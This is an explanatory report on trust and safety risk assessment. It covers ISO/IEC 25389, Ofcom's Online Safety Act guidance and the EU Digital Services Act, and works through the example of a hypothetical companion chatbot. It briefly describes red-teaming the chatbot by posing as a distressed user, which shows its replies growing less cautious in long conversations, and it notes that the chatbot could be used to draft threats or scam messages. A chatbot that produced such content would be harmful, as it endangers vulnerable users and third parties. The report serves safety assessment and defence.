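# Risk profiles and red teaming in trust and safety work: what the best-practice literature recommends

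## What do trust and safety teams do, and who sets out their best practice?

Trust and safety is the work of preventing, finding and responding to harmful content and behaviour on a digital product. Teams do this work at companies that run social networks, marketplaces, dating apps, games and, more recently, chatbots. The teams write the rules for users, decide what happens to posts that break them, hear appeals, and alert the police when someone's life is in danger. They also advise the engineers who build new features. Content moderation, meaning the review of individual posts and accounts, is only part of the job.

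David Sullivan, who directs an industry consortium called the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, traces the name "trust and safety" to online commerce companies like eBay, where "trust" meant that a buyer could rely on a seller (interview in Tews, 2026, *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety*). Before the early 2000s almost no technology company had a dedicated team, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, and early efforts to look for abuse proactively mostly targeted spam accounts. Then public posts grew enormously with social media, the big platforms built large moderation teams, and governments began to legislate. Attention has since moved towards "safety by design", which means building a product so that harm is less likely. In *This is why you need to know more about digital trust*, Sullivan (2022) still described the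 work as largely unknown outside a narrow network of experts.

Trust and safety is closest to information security. *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft Stanford University textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, separates the two by whether the system worked as its engineers intended. A hacker who exploits a database to get private messages has broken a technical control, so the case belongs to security. But if someone sends a cruel message, and the network stores it accurately and shows it to the right person, harm occurs even though the system worked as intended, so this is a trust and safety problem.

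### What counts as a risk

The field's most formal vocabulary is in the international standard ISO/IEC 25389, *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025). The standard defines trust and safety as the field and practices that manage "content- and conduct-related risk". That risk is the possibility of illegal, dangerous or otherwise harmful content or behaviour that a product's policies and terms of service prohibit, including risks to human rights. Content covers text, images, audio and video. Conduct is what users do through the product, even when part of it happens offline.

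A hypothetical company launched a companion chatbot eight months ago, markets it to adults, and has 5 million monthly registered users. Users chat with it privately and can share the characters they create in a public gallery, which the company does not rank. The chatbot is a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images, audio, video or actions in response to a user's request. Content risk would include a gallery character that praises self-starvation. Conduct risk would include a user getting the chatbot to draft threats and then sending them to a former partner.

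The definition covers only what the company's policies prohibit, so whoever writes those policies also decides much of what the team will look for. For example, some users may come to rely on the companion so heavily that they drop their friends. If the company has no rule about dependence, this harm falls outside the definition, however serious it is. ISO/IEC count AI-generated text as content, yet they describe the risks as ones "created by user generated content and conduct" and refer readers to other standards for artificial intelligence, so it is unclear where the chatbot's own replies fit.

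### Five practices that feed one another

Five practices recur in the advice written for these teams, and they work best as a repeating cycle. The team starts with a risk profile, a structured description of the harms the product could enable and the features, users and markets that make them more likely. Researchers take a list of suspected harms from the profile and check it against what people actually do with the product. Analysts use the findings to decide which indicators to set up. An indicator is a number tracked over time to measure harm or the response to it. A common one is prevalence, the share of content, views or conversations that breaks the rules, estimated from a random sample.

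The analysts' numbers, and the gaps in them, help a team see where it would learn the most by attacking the product. Red teaming is this kind of attack, a structured test in which people or programs act as adversaries to find how a product fails or can be misused. The red team passes its list of failures to the staff who revise the usage policy (the rules on what users may do with the product and what it may produce) and the safeguards (any measures that lower a risk, such as filters, default settings or human review). Some risk remains after every such change. The next version of the profile includes this residual risk and any effects the changes had on the product.

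For the companion chatbot, one cycle might start with a risk profile that lists self-harm as a possible danger of private chats. Researchers learn that many distressed users write late at night. Analysts sample those conversations and count the replies that break the rules. Red teamers then pose as a distressed user over many messages and find that the chatbot's replies become less cautious as the conversation gets longer. The policy staff add a rule for long conversations and a matching safeguard, and someone has to check whether users now start new chats instead.

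All five depend on risk assessment, which means identifying harms, rating their likelihood and severity, and recording the evidence. The Trust & Safety Professional Association notes in its curriculum that the most common kinds of abuse, such as spam, are seldom the worst, so a team that ranked harms by frequency alone would spend most of its time on spam. Stamos and colleagues would also consider how responsible the particular product is for enabling the abuse.

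Teams do not have to follow the cycle in this order. The association's curriculum places most risk assessments before launch, when there are no users to study and nothing to measure yet.

### Who writes the advice, and whom it binds

Only the regulators' part of this literature is backed by law. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, the UK regulator Ofcom must publish guidance on risk assessment for search engines and for services where users encounter one another's content. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) contains both duties and suggestions. A provider must assess the risk of illegal content, consider unintended as well as intended uses of its service, and take account of the Ofcom Risk Profiles, which list service features linked to each kind of illegal harm. It may choose its own method, but Ofcom expects a separate, reasoned risk level for each of 18 kinds of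 priority illegal content, including terrorism, fraud and intimate image abuse. A provider that fails in its duties risks a penalty of up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Because Ofcom enforces these duties, it has an obvious interest in records that it can check against its own codes of practice. The guidance also covers only illegal harms, so it would not apply to a lonely adult's dependence on a chatbot.

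ISO/IEC 25389, *Information technology — Safe framework*, is not binding, although it sounds more authoritative than a regulator's guidance. The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership wrote it, and a joint committee of ISO and IEC adopted it under a procedure for taking over existing specifications. Voting on the draft closed on 7 January 2025, and ISO/IEC published the 26-page final text that June, free of charge. The standard contains the same practices as the partnership's earlier list in almost the same words, with "company" changed to "organization". The ISO label adds the approval of a formal standards process.

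The Partnership belongs to the companies it advises. AdPlayer.Pro's *Digital Trust & Safety Partnership*, a software vendor's glossary entry and a weak source, says the Partnership was founded at the beginning of 2021 and lists Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter, Reddit and Discord among its members. Farzaneh Badiei, the Partnership's head of outreach, told Tews that it is an industry consortium that consults civil society groups, not a multi-stakeholder body. In 2022 the Partnership released its first synthesis of self-assessments, covering ten companies. Morar (2022), in *Tech Firms Take First Step Toward Self-Regulation on Trust & Safety*, welcomed the effort but noted that readers could not compare the companies or check what they had reported. Morar also raised the danger of "cartelization", with rival platforms settling on the same policies.

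The members have a stake in how much influence the document has. In April 2026 the Partnership and the Global Network Initiative, which works on free expression and privacy, held a forum on risk assessment in Dublin. Google hosted and sponsored it, with support from Meta, Bing and TikTok, and the organisers did not invite regulators because they wanted to encourage candour. According to the organisers' *2026 Rights & Risks Forum Event Report* (2026), participants, who included academics and civil society experts, broadly agreed that legal requirements should build on frameworks such as ISO/IEC 25389. If legislators follow that advice, companies will be subject to rules based on their own list. The list may still be sound, since people who have run moderation at scale know things that outsiders do not. But the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership presented it as an attempt to "articulate current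 industry efforts", so "best practice" here means what large platforms already do, whether or not anyone has compared it with alternatives and found it better.

The remaining sources are not binding either. The Trust & Safety Professional Association writes for people who do the work or want to, and its curriculum is more practical than the standard because it includes tools, metrics and examples from particular companies. The association has an interest in building up a profession, and it tends to present company measures favourably. Sector guides cover one kind of harm in more depth. The association recommends one from the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, on assessing the risk of child sexual exploitation during product development.

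Companies also publish accounts of their own work, including papers on red teaming. These accounts contain details that outsiders could not supply, but the company chooses what to disclose, and readers usually have no other source to check them against.

Academic researchers are the most free to report failures. The Journal of Online Trust and Safety (2026), published at Stanford, devoted its September 2026 issue to people in what its editors call the Majority World, with peer-reviewed articles on topics including deepfake abuse and safety tests in languages with little training data. But academia and industry overlap in places. Alex Stamos was Facebook's chief security officer before he taught the subject, and he says he wants trust and safety to become a regular part of engineers' training.

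### What the standard asks for

ISO/IEC 25389 has two layers. On top are five commitments, which organisations "should" meet. Below them are 35 example practices, which organisations "may consider".

| Commitment | Number of practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Product development: identify, evaluate and adjust for risks while building the product | 9 | Making one team or manager accountable for acting on trust and safety feedback; evaluating the product again after launch |
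| Product governance: adopt explainable processes for making and changing rules | 7 | Explaining policies to users in plain language; recording how staff interpret them |
| Product enforcement: carry out the rules | 9 | Giving users an easy way to report violations; protecting the wellbeing of staff who review disturbing material |
| Product improvement: assess and improve the processes | 5 | Using risk assessments to decide where resources go; gathering feedback from civil society groups |
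| Product transparency: publish policies and report on actions taken | 5 | Issuing periodic transparency reports; telling users when the company acts against their content |

Nearly all of the 35 practices describe how to organise the work. They do not set a maximum time for answering a report, for instance, or an acceptable level of prevalence. Badiei described them to Tews as agnostic about content and conduct, so they contain no separate programme for disinformation or any other single issue. A marketplace and a video site can therefore both use them, but they are also hard to fail. The accompanying rating scale, which runs from "ad hoc" to "optimized", likewise grades how orderly and well reviewed a company's processes are, not how much harm its users suffer.

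The list has begun to appear in advice on AI. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) ends with advice for chatbot makers under the same five headings, in the same order: safety by design, explainable governance, enforcement, continuous improvement and transparency. It argues that the practices for handling chatbot risks already exist, even if the risks are new.

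### Is red teaming standard practice?

Four of the five practices in the loop appear in recognisable form in ISO/IEC 25389. An annex contains the risk profile questionnaire, whose yes/no answers help a company decide how deep an assessment should go. The example practices mention patterns of abuse and user research, the pages on testing suggest using random samples to track violation rates, and one commitment deals with rules. The fifth practice, red teaming, is missing, and the term never appears in the text.

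The closest match to red teaming is a practice under product development, which suggests "using in-house or third-party teams to conduct risk assessments". A team can do that without attacking anything. Another practice is for companies to weigh a feature's ease of use against its ability to resist abuse, but the standard leaves the method open. Its deeper assessments include a "test" step, but this means checking documents and data samples to see whether existing safeguards work. ISO/IEC add that no standardised testing methodologies exist for trust and safety.

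Unlike the standard, the Trust & Safety Professional Association's curriculum for practitioners explicitly lists red-teaming exercises, in which internal and external experts look for weaknesses in a specific product or feature, alongside product risk assessments. The association's *SbD*, an introduction to safety by design, also pairs the two as ways to catch problems early.

Ofcom has been more cautious. Its *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper with no force as guidance, reported that every major developer of generative AI models claimed to do some form of red teaming. It also found no clear consensus on how to conduct red teaming or what it should lead to, and no industry standards for judging whether it was done well. Ofcom left open whether it would later recommend the method in its codes. Its 2026 guidance on illegal content lists the results of product testing as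 "enhanced" evidence, which providers should consider when basic evidence, such as user complaints, is not enough for an accurate assessment. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes red teaming as "increasingly used" to find vulnerabilities in AI systems.

A company could therefore adopt all 35 practices without ever attacking its own product. It could also count a red-team exercise as its way of doing the risk assessments that the standard mentions, because the list is open-ended. "Standard practice" fairly describes what the major AI developers said they were doing by 2024, though "red teaming of some form" can mean a week's work by specialists or an afternoon of trying offensive prompts. For trust and safety teams in general, the documents support a weaker claim: their professional association recommends red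 teaming, but their international standard does not include it.

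## How is a product's risk profile drawn up?

Most risk profiles start with yes/no questions about who uses the product, what they can do with it and where they live. Under ISO/IEC 25389, a company counts its yes answers and uses the total to help decide how thoroughly to examine its own trust and safety practices. Under Ofcom's guidance, a company looks up which illegal harms go with each yes answer, gathers evidence about each harm and rates each one separately. The companion chatbot has a low ISO/IEC count but a high rating for one of Ofcom's harms. Both results can be right, because the count measures how many risky features a product has, while the rating measures how bad one particular harm could be.

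### Counting features with the ISO/IEC questionnaire

ISO/IEC list 20 questions in five groups. A company answers them for one product at a time and should base its answers on documents, such as its marketing material and public reports. For the companion chatbot, the answer is yes to eight of the questions.

| Group | What the questions cover | The chatbot's yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Product purpose (4 questions) | Whether the main purpose is interaction between users, making or consuming content, offline meetings, or economic transactions | Content |
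| Intended ages (3) | Whether the company markets the product to children under 13, to minors aged 13 to 18, or to adults only | Adults only |
| Intended users (2) | Whether the product is mainly for consumers or for enterprises | Consumers |
| Features (8) | User-generated content; payment for that content; non-public content; live streaming; a marketplace; curation or algorithmic promotion; other risky features, such as generative AI; release in the past year | User-generated content; non-public content; generative AI; release in the past year |
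| Target market (3) | More than 20 languages; more than 30 countries; a new service in a region, or a new region for the company, in the past year | New service in a region |

Some of these answers need judgement. The chatbot's users talk to characters, not to each other, so the answer to the question about interaction is no. The answer to the question about promotion is also no, because the company does not rank the gallery. That second answer would become yes if staff began picking a "character of the week" to help it spread, because ISO/IEC treat curation for virality the same way as an algorithm.

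The number of yes answers is one of four inputs. Suppose the company behind the chatbot is a start-up with 150 employees and little revenue.

| Input | Low | Medium | High | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers | Fewer than 10 | 10 to 15 | More than 15 | 8 |
| Monthly active registered users, averaged over a year | Under 100 million | 100 to 500 million | Over 500 million | 5 million |
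| Company's revenue in the previous year | Under €25 billion | €25 to €100 billion | Over €100 billion | Far below €25 billion |
| Employees | Under 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Over 100,000 | 150 |

ISO/IEC combine the inputs in pairs. Yes answers and user numbers give the impact of the product, while revenue and staff give the size of the organisation. Each pair takes the higher of its two ratings, so it is low only if both inputs are low. A matrix then converts the two results into one of three levels of assessment. A very large company with a high-impact product gets Level 3, the most thorough. The chatbot has low impact and comes from a small company, so it gets Level 1.

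The levels differ mainly in how much the company checks for itself and how much it takes from conversations with staff.

| Activity | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial workshops with staff | Full | Full | Full |
| Questionnaire about the company's practices | Limited | Targeted | Full |
| Collecting and reviewing documents | None | Targeted | Full |
| Testing whether safeguards work | None | Targeted | Full |
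| Detailed results and a plan for improvement | None | Targeted | Full |

At Level 1, the start-up would discuss its self-harm filter in a workshop but would not have to test it on a sample of conversations to see what it misses.

The standard is inconsistent about the thresholds. The main text puts the line between low and medium at 10 yes answers, but the worked examples in Annex A put it at 5, with medium running from 5 to 15 and high above that. On the annex's figures, the chatbot's eight answers are medium. Since the higher rating in a pair is used, its impact becomes medium too, and the company has a reason to consider a Level 2 assessment. The standard doesn't explain the difference. The main text probably deserves more weight, because the annex only illustrates it. But the drafters call all of these thresholds "proposed", and they expected to refine the ones for company size after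 the first self-assessments. They offer no evidence that a product with ten yes answers causes more harm than one with nine.

### What the count leaves out

Each yes adds one point, whatever the question is about. Marketing to children under 13, marketing only to adults, offering live video and offering the product in more than 20 languages each add one point. Generative AI has no question of its own. It is an example in a catch-all question about other risky features, so a chatbot that remembered its users' secrets, spoke in a cloned voice and generated pictures would get a single point for all three.

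The arithmetic has some odd results. Every product gets at least two points, because the company has to choose a main purpose and a main type of user. A consumer product with one main purpose and an adults-only market cannot get more than 14 points, even if it has all eight features and meets all three market conditions, so the questionnaire can never rate it high. Two of the companion chatbot's 8 points are for being new. Unless the company expands again, the score will fall to 6 once the chatbot has been on the market for a year, without any change in its safety.

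The count only guides how deep an assessment should go, so these faults are less serious than they would be in a measure of danger. ISO/IEC reason that products with more of these features generally have a broader and more complex set of risks. This is plausible, and a company with thirty products needs a quick way to decide where to look hardest. A low count means that the product has few of the listed features and that the company can start with a lighter assessment. The product may still be unsafe, because the count doesn't measure how badly any single feature could hurt someone.

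The last step in the ISO/IEC standard is optional and lets a company adjust the level if it knows of circumstances that the inputs miss, such as rapid growth, a new market, major changes to the product, a recent merger, the results of earlier audits, or social and political upheaval. ISO/IEC expect companies to use this step mostly to raise the level. The chatbot's owner has at least one good reason to raise it, because the company has just entered a new region. But the standard is for internal use, so nobody outside the company would know if it chose not to.

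The size thresholds also suit very large services, since a product with 99 million users still counts as low on user volume. Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026) sets the threshold for a large service at an average of 7 million monthly UK users, roughly a tenth of the population.

### From features to harms: the Ofcom Risk Profiles

Ofcom's guidance covers the chatbot's gallery, where users come across one another's characters. The legal position of private chats is less clear. *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), a note by the law firm RPC, advises chatbot companies to consider whether users could share the output where other users would see it, because that could trigger legal duties. The worked example here covers both the gallery and the chats, since the method works for the whole product whichever parts the law covers.

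Ofcom recommends four steps:

1. Find out which kinds of illegal content need assessing, and which of the product's features make them more likely.
2. Use evidence to rate the risk of each kind.
3. Choose safeguards, put them in place and record the decisions.
4. Report the results to senior management, monitor the safeguards, and review the assessment.

For the first step, Ofcom has sorted more than 130 criminal offences into 18 kinds of priority illegal content. They are terrorism; child sexual exploitation and abuse; hate; harassment, stalking, threats and abuse; controlling or coercive behaviour; intimate image abuse; extreme pornography; sexual exploitation of adults; human trafficking; unlawful immigration; fraud and financial offences; proceeds of crime; drugs; firearms, knives and other weapons; encouraging or assisting suicide and serious self-harm; foreign interference; animal cruelty;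 and cyberflashing. All other illegal content gets a single additional rating.

There were 17 kinds until June 2026. Ofcom's *New priority offences* (2026) explains that the government had added two offences to the priority list the previous December: encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, and cyberflashing, which means sending someone a picture of genitals to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification. Ofcom gave cyberflashing its own entry but put self-harm in the same entry as suicide, because it found that the two have the same risk factors and that much of the evidence overlaps. Many charities agreed with the merger, but some worried that it would hide differences between the two. The Online Safety Act Network, for example, told Ofcom that suicide content is most dangerous when it gives instructions and often appears in small forums, while harmful self-harm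 content can involve bullying or abuse in private groups. A provider now gives one rating for both, but Ofcom still expects it to use different evidence for each.

A provider uses the Ofcom Risk Profiles by answering yes/no questions, as in the ISO/IEC questionnaire, but each yes leads to a named risk factor and the kinds of harm most strongly associated with it. Suppose the chatbot's gallery shows a picture of each character and its creator's username, which need not be a real name. Users can search the gallery but cannot post links, comment or message each other. The company would answer yes to the questions about user profiles, anonymous posting, images and searching for user-generated content. None of the seven service types on the list, which include social media, messaging and gaming, fits a companion chatbot well. If the company decided that the gallery made the chatbot a social media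 service, the profile would link it to an increased risk of every kind of illegal harm.

Ofcom also says every provider must consider three general factors: its user base, its business model, and its commercial profile. The last applies directly to the start-up. Young companies may lack the staff and money to manage risk, fast growth makes risk harder to manage, and offenders may choose a service where they expect their posts to go undetected.

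The two questionnaires treat children differently. ISO/IEC ask whom the company markets the product to, and the start-up can truthfully reply that it markets to adults. Ofcom asks whether under-18s actually use the service, which the start-up can't answer by pointing to its adults-only advertising. According to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), children are adopting chatbots faster than adults, and both groups use them for companionship. In an example Ofcom invented, a social network's terms require users to be at least 16, but it has no effective age checks and younger children are known to use it. It has also been named in police cases, so its provider rates its risk of grooming as high. A service that children are likely to use also needs a separate children's risk assessment, with its own record.

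The questions in the Risk Profiles deal with how users find, follow, message and influence each other. None covers the chatbot's most important feature, a long private conversation with a machine, so for now a companion company that only answered the questions would overlook the main thing it sells. Ofcom calls the profiles a starting point and expects providers to add any characteristics that the lists omit. In June it added research on AI chatbots and self-harm to its longer evidence review, the Register of Risks, and in November it published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions.

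### Rating two harms for the chatbot

In the rating step a provider judges likelihood and impact. Likelihood is the chance that users will encounter the illegal content, or that someone will use the service to commit or help with the offence. Impact combines severity with reach: how badly the harm affects people, including people who have never used the service, and how many it could affect. Providers base both judgements on evidence, including user data and past incidents. Ofcom describes four possible ratings in its Risk Level Tables, and the general table amounts to roughly this:

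| Rating | Typical grounds |
|---|---|
| Negligible | The harm is impossible or extremely unlikely on this service |
| Low | No evidence of the harm and few or no risk factors, or comprehensive safeguards that demonstrably work; limited impact |
| Medium | Some evidence of the harm, or several risk factors and no proof that the safeguards work; moderate impact; scope to affect many people, more likely with 700,000 to 7 million monthly UK users |
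| High | Significant evidence of the harm, or many risk factors and no effective safeguards; severe impact, even on a few people; scope to affect very many, more likely with over 7 million monthly UK users |

A provider should use judgement when applying the table. A large audience is weak evidence of risk by itself, but a substantial amount of illegal content normally means a high rating, even if the safeguards look good. If the evidence doesn't settle which level applies, Ofcom expects the provider to choose the higher one.

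The Risk Profiles link 14 risk factors to fraud, for example, and the companion chatbot has three of them: user profiles, the possibility of fake profiles, and a searchable gallery. Suppose that the chatbot has 400,000 UK users, that none of their complaints in eight months has concerned fraud, and that staff found no scams in a sample of gallery characters. Users cannot message or pay each other, so a swindler has no easy way to reach a victim inside the product. The company also has to consider whether the chatbot would help someone commit fraud elsewhere, for instance by writing messages for a romance scam. A low rating is reasonable if staff have tested this and the chatbot reliably refuses, but the company will have to reconsider if the chatbot writes the messages on request.

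The chatbot has only two of the 13 risk factors linked to suicide and self-harm: anonymous profiles and images. On that count, it looks slightly safer here than it does for fraud. But suppose that moderators have removed nine gallery characters that coached users to starve or cut themselves, and that nobody at the company has reviewed the several thousand private conversations users had already opened with them. Ofcom notes that encouraging an eating disorder can amount to the self-harm offence, so at least some of these characters may have been illegal.

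Nine characters is a very small number, and 400,000 UK users is below the table's range for medium. But Ofcom rules out a low rating when the harm is severe, even if there are only a few instances, so the rating must be medium or high. The company could justify medium because it removed the characters and knows of no user who was hurt. However, the harm could be fatal, and the company does not know what happened in several thousand chats. High is the better answer, given the instruction to choose the higher level when the evidence is inconclusive. A reasonable assessor could still disagree, and this dependence on judgement is a weakness of the method, since two companies with the same facts might file different ratings.

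Ofcom's guidance includes invented examples that show how little a service's size can matter to its risk rating, though it warns providers not to justify their own ratings by comparison with them. In one example, a support forum for people with suicidal thoughts has 50,000 monthly UK users, far below the 100 million needed to reach medium on the ISO/IEC scale for user volume. It still rates high for suicide and self-harm because of a substantial number of reports, slow moderation and the severity of the harm. In another, a travel search engine with 10 million monthly UK users has negligible risk of the same harm.

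The example closest to the chatbot is a file-sharing service with 60,000 monthly UK users. Its provider knows of only a few cases in which users shared child sexual abuse images. But users can form closed groups that nobody reviews, so the provider cannot tell how common the problem is and rates the service as high risk. Private chats with a companion chatbot pose the same difficulty, since only the victim could report anything and an absence of reports is therefore poor evidence of safety.

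The company also rates the product with its current safeguards in place, so the ratings describe residual risk. A safeguard can lower a rating only if the company can show that it works. The start-up's self-harm filter should not count for much until someone has tested it, and an ISO/IEC Level 1 assessment would not include that test.

### Severity, frequency and the four factors

The Trust & Safety Professional Association adds scale (how many people a harm affects) and frequency (how often it recurs) to severity and likelihood. It warns that the most common abuses are seldom the most serious, but widely used scoring methods make this warning hard to follow.

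Suppose the chatbot's moderators remove 4,000 spam characters a month, compared with nine self-harm coaches in eight months. To keep spam from ranking first on volume alone, many organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Spam gets 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, while self-harm coaching gets 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, so both score 5. A nuisance and a possible death rank equally because a scale from 1 to 5 implies that the worst harm is only five times as bad as the mildest. Ofcom avoids this problem by using a table instead of multiplying. In its table, severe impact can justify a high rating even if the harm affects few people.

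The Trust & Safety Professional Association groups the factors that shape these risks under four headings: the design of the product and its business model, the characteristics of its users, the wider environment, and geography and culture. Because these headings start from people and circumstances, they can reveal harms that a list of features or crimes would miss. The table applies them to two harms on the companion chatbot, including unhealthy dependence, which is not a crime.

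| Factor | Encouragement of self-harm | Unhealthy dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Design and business model | Private chats that no bystander can see; characters written by strangers | A companion that is always available; subscription income that depends on users coming back |
| Users | People in distress; teenagers who ignore the age rule | People who are lonely or recently bereaved |
| Outside events | Heavy news coverage of a celebrity's suicide | A rival companion service closes and its most attached users move over |
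| Geography and culture | A filter that works poorly in the new region's language; crisis lines that differ by country | Places where mental health care is scarce |

The geography row shows that the ISO/IEC count, which gave the chatbot one point for entering a new region, misses why the move might matter. According to the curriculum, a product built for one market can create new risks in another because laws, politics and patterns of abuse differ. Someone at the start-up has to check whether the filter recognises slang for self-harm in the new language and whether the helpline that the chatbot recommends takes calls from the region, since neither a count nor a list of offences would include this information.

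The business model deserves the same attention. The Trust & Safety Professional Association notes that advertising and subscriptions may give a platform an incentive to spread harmful content and keep people engaged with it. This conflict is stronger for a company that offers a companion product, because a user who cannot stop talking to the companion may be both the company's best customer and the person most at risk.

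### What a rating sets in motion

Under the UK law, a service's risk ratings affect which measures apply to it. Ofcom calls a service low-risk if its risk is low or negligible for every kind of priority illegal content, and the fewest measures apply to these services. A service with one medium or high rating is single-risk, and a service with two or more is multi-risk. More measures apply at each level. Some measures apply only to particular harms. A provider that adopts all the applicable measures in the codes of practice counts as complying with the duties they cover. It can choose other measures, but it must record them and explain how they meet the duties.

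Merging suicide and self-harm into one entry therefore affects which measures apply to a service. Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity, and the Online Safety Act Network pointed out that a small service with both problems and no others would have been multi-risk under separate entries, but is now single-risk and escapes some measures. Ofcom replied that few such services exist, that separate entries would have added only marginal benefit, and that they would have made compliance more costly and complex for everyone else. The companion chatbot could be one of these few services. If suicide and self-harm is its only medium or high rating, the merger reduces what the codes recommend for it.

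Some of the measures would also do little for the chatbot. Ofcom's measures for services at risk of suicide and self-harm content include tools to block other users, an option to disable comments, and tests of recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what to show people. These are of little use in a gallery with no ranking, comments or messages. Ofcom encourages providers to add their own measures where the codes leave risks untreated, and a companion chatbot would have to rely mostly on those additions.

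A provider has an incentive to rate its own risks too low, because every medium or high rating can bring more obligations. The main check on this is the record of the assessment, which must give the evidence and reasoning behind each rating and name the person responsible. Ofcom can demand to see it at any time, and it does challenge assessments. By late 2025 it had asked 11 platforms to revisit theirs, according to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessments policy briefing* (2025), a campaign group's paper that is otherwise critical of Ofcom.

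### Systemic risk under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, covers more kinds of harm but applies its risk assessment duty to far fewer companies. Under Article 34, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic risks" from the design, operation or use of their services. The law names four groups of risks: the spread of illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on elections, civic debate and public security; and effects connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Like UK providers, these companies must consider the severity and probability of each risk.

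The British duty to assess illegal content has no minimum size, so the chatbot start-up must assess any part of its product that the law covers. The European duty applies only to online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, and the start-up has 5 million worldwide. The European categories, however, are broad enough to include lawful harms. A companion service that met the European criteria would have to consider whether it damaged people's mental well-being, and dependence would be hard to leave out. But a category as broad as "negative effects on civic discourse" is much harder to rate or check than the presence of a particular crime.

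A company subject to both the European and British regimes can reuse some of its work. Ofcom lets providers use a European assessment as evidence for the British one, and it chose its recommended review period partly to match the European yearly cycle.

### When to assess again

A risk profile goes out of date even if the company doesn't change the product, because users find new things to do with it and offenders learn. ISO/IEC suggest evaluating a product after launch and in response to incidents, but set no interval. UK providers must complete an assessment within three months of launch, so the deadline for the companion chatbot, now eight months old, passed five months ago. After that, Ofcom recommends a review at least every 12 months. *Risk Assessment under the UK Online Safety Act* (Fukuoka, 2025), a set of slides from Ofcom's head of governance and risk management strategy, describes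 assessments as "part of a living process, not an administrative process".

A provider must reassess sooner if Ofcom significantly changes its Risk Profiles or if the provider plans a significant change to its product. The June 2026 update to the Risk Profiles was a significant change, so providers had to revise their assessments to include self-harm and cyberflashing even if they had altered nothing themselves. When the provider is changing the product, it must complete the assessment before making the change. The new assessment can concentrate on the effects of the change, but it must cover any other parts of the service that the change affects.

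Ofcom considers a change significant if it is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on the risk to users. Likely cases include changes that:

- alter the risk factors in the last assessment, such as a new messaging feature;
- affect a large share of users or a vulnerable group, or bring in a different kind of user;
- weaken the safeguards that the provider adopted after the last assessment;
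- change the revenue model, growth strategy or ownership in a way that affects the design.

The size of the service also matters, since a fairly minor change on a large service can affect more people than a major change on a small one. Relevant changes can include staff cuts, a new rule on adult content, or even a less prominent button for reporting abuse.

The start-up might plan to rank its gallery by popularity and let creators charge for their characters. Each change adds a yes to the ISO/IEC questionnaire, raising the count from 8 to 10 and moving the product from low to medium. In Ofcom's terms, ranking adds a content recommender system, one of the 13 factors linked to suicide and self-harm. It could show the next self-harm coach to far more people before a moderator finds it. Payment changes the revenue model and may give creators a reason to write more extreme characters. The company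 would have to assess both effects before launch, without data on how people use the new gallery.

Replacing the language model behind the chatbot is a harder case. Ofcom's guidance gives a new machine learning model in a recommender system as an example of a significant change, but it has no example about the model that writes a chatbot's replies. The general test seems to cover this case, because a new model can alter every answer that every user receives, and it may refuse less often in long conversations even if it did well in short tests. But AI companies update their models often, and very minor or routine changes do not require a new assessment. A provider that ships an update every few weeks will have to either assess almost continuously or decide which updates are too minor to need a new assessment, and be ready to explain those decisions to a regulator.

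## How do teams learn what people actually do with a product?

The start-up wrote its companion chatbot's risk profile mostly from a feature list and its own plans for the product. Its staff intended the chatbot for light conversation, but some users may treat it as a therapist, and others may have it draft messages to people who have blocked them. A profile written this way will include such uses only if somebody happens to think of them. Ofcom therefore warns providers that a risk assessment should not be "a theoretical exercise" and tells them to consider evidence of how people use the service, or could use it.

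In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, Potapov writes that people could probably use most growing companies' generative AI products in ways the founders never intended, and that the founders may not know. Potapov works for the Tech Coalition, whose members cooperate against online child sexual abuse, and has a reason to stress the danger because the article invites companies to join. Still, one of the article's examples shows why misuse can be hard to notice. Someone could write a manipulative script with one company's chatbot, imitate a trusted person with another's voice tool, and make false evidence with a third's image generator. Each company might see only a fairly ordinary request.

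### Core and enhanced evidence

Ofcom sorts the evidence for a risk assessment into core and enhanced inputs. Every provider should consider the core inputs. Large services, and any service with multiple specific risk factors for a kind of illegal harm, should also consider the enhanced inputs.

| Group | Ofcom's input | What the chatbot start-up could use |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Risk factors from the Ofcom Risk Profiles, with the matching parts of the Register of Risks | Anonymous profiles and images, which Ofcom links to suicide and self-harm |
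| Core | User complaints and reports | Reports about gallery characters |
| Core | User data, such as age, language and groups at risk | Signs that teenagers use the chatbot |
| Core | Analysis of past incidents | The nine characters that coached users in self-harm |
| Core | Evidence from existing controls | How often the self-harm filter steps in |
| Enhanced | Product testing and the results of content moderation | Trial conversations; removals by type of harm |
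| Enhanced | Internal and independent experts | The chatbot's engineers; a psychiatrist |
| Enhanced | Research, and consultation with users and representative groups | Interviews with heavy users; meetings with a suicide prevention charity |
| Enhanced | External audits | An outside check of how moderators apply the rules |

The start-up is small, but its chatbot has two of the risk factors for suicide and self-harm and three of those for fraud. If two counts as "multiple", the company should look for enhanced evidence on both harms. A provider already has most of the core inputs, but they are not always more reliable than the enhanced evidence.

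### Complaints and past incidents

A complaint requires someone to notice a problem, object to it and report it. In a private chat, only the user can do this, and a user in serious trouble may not think anything is wrong.

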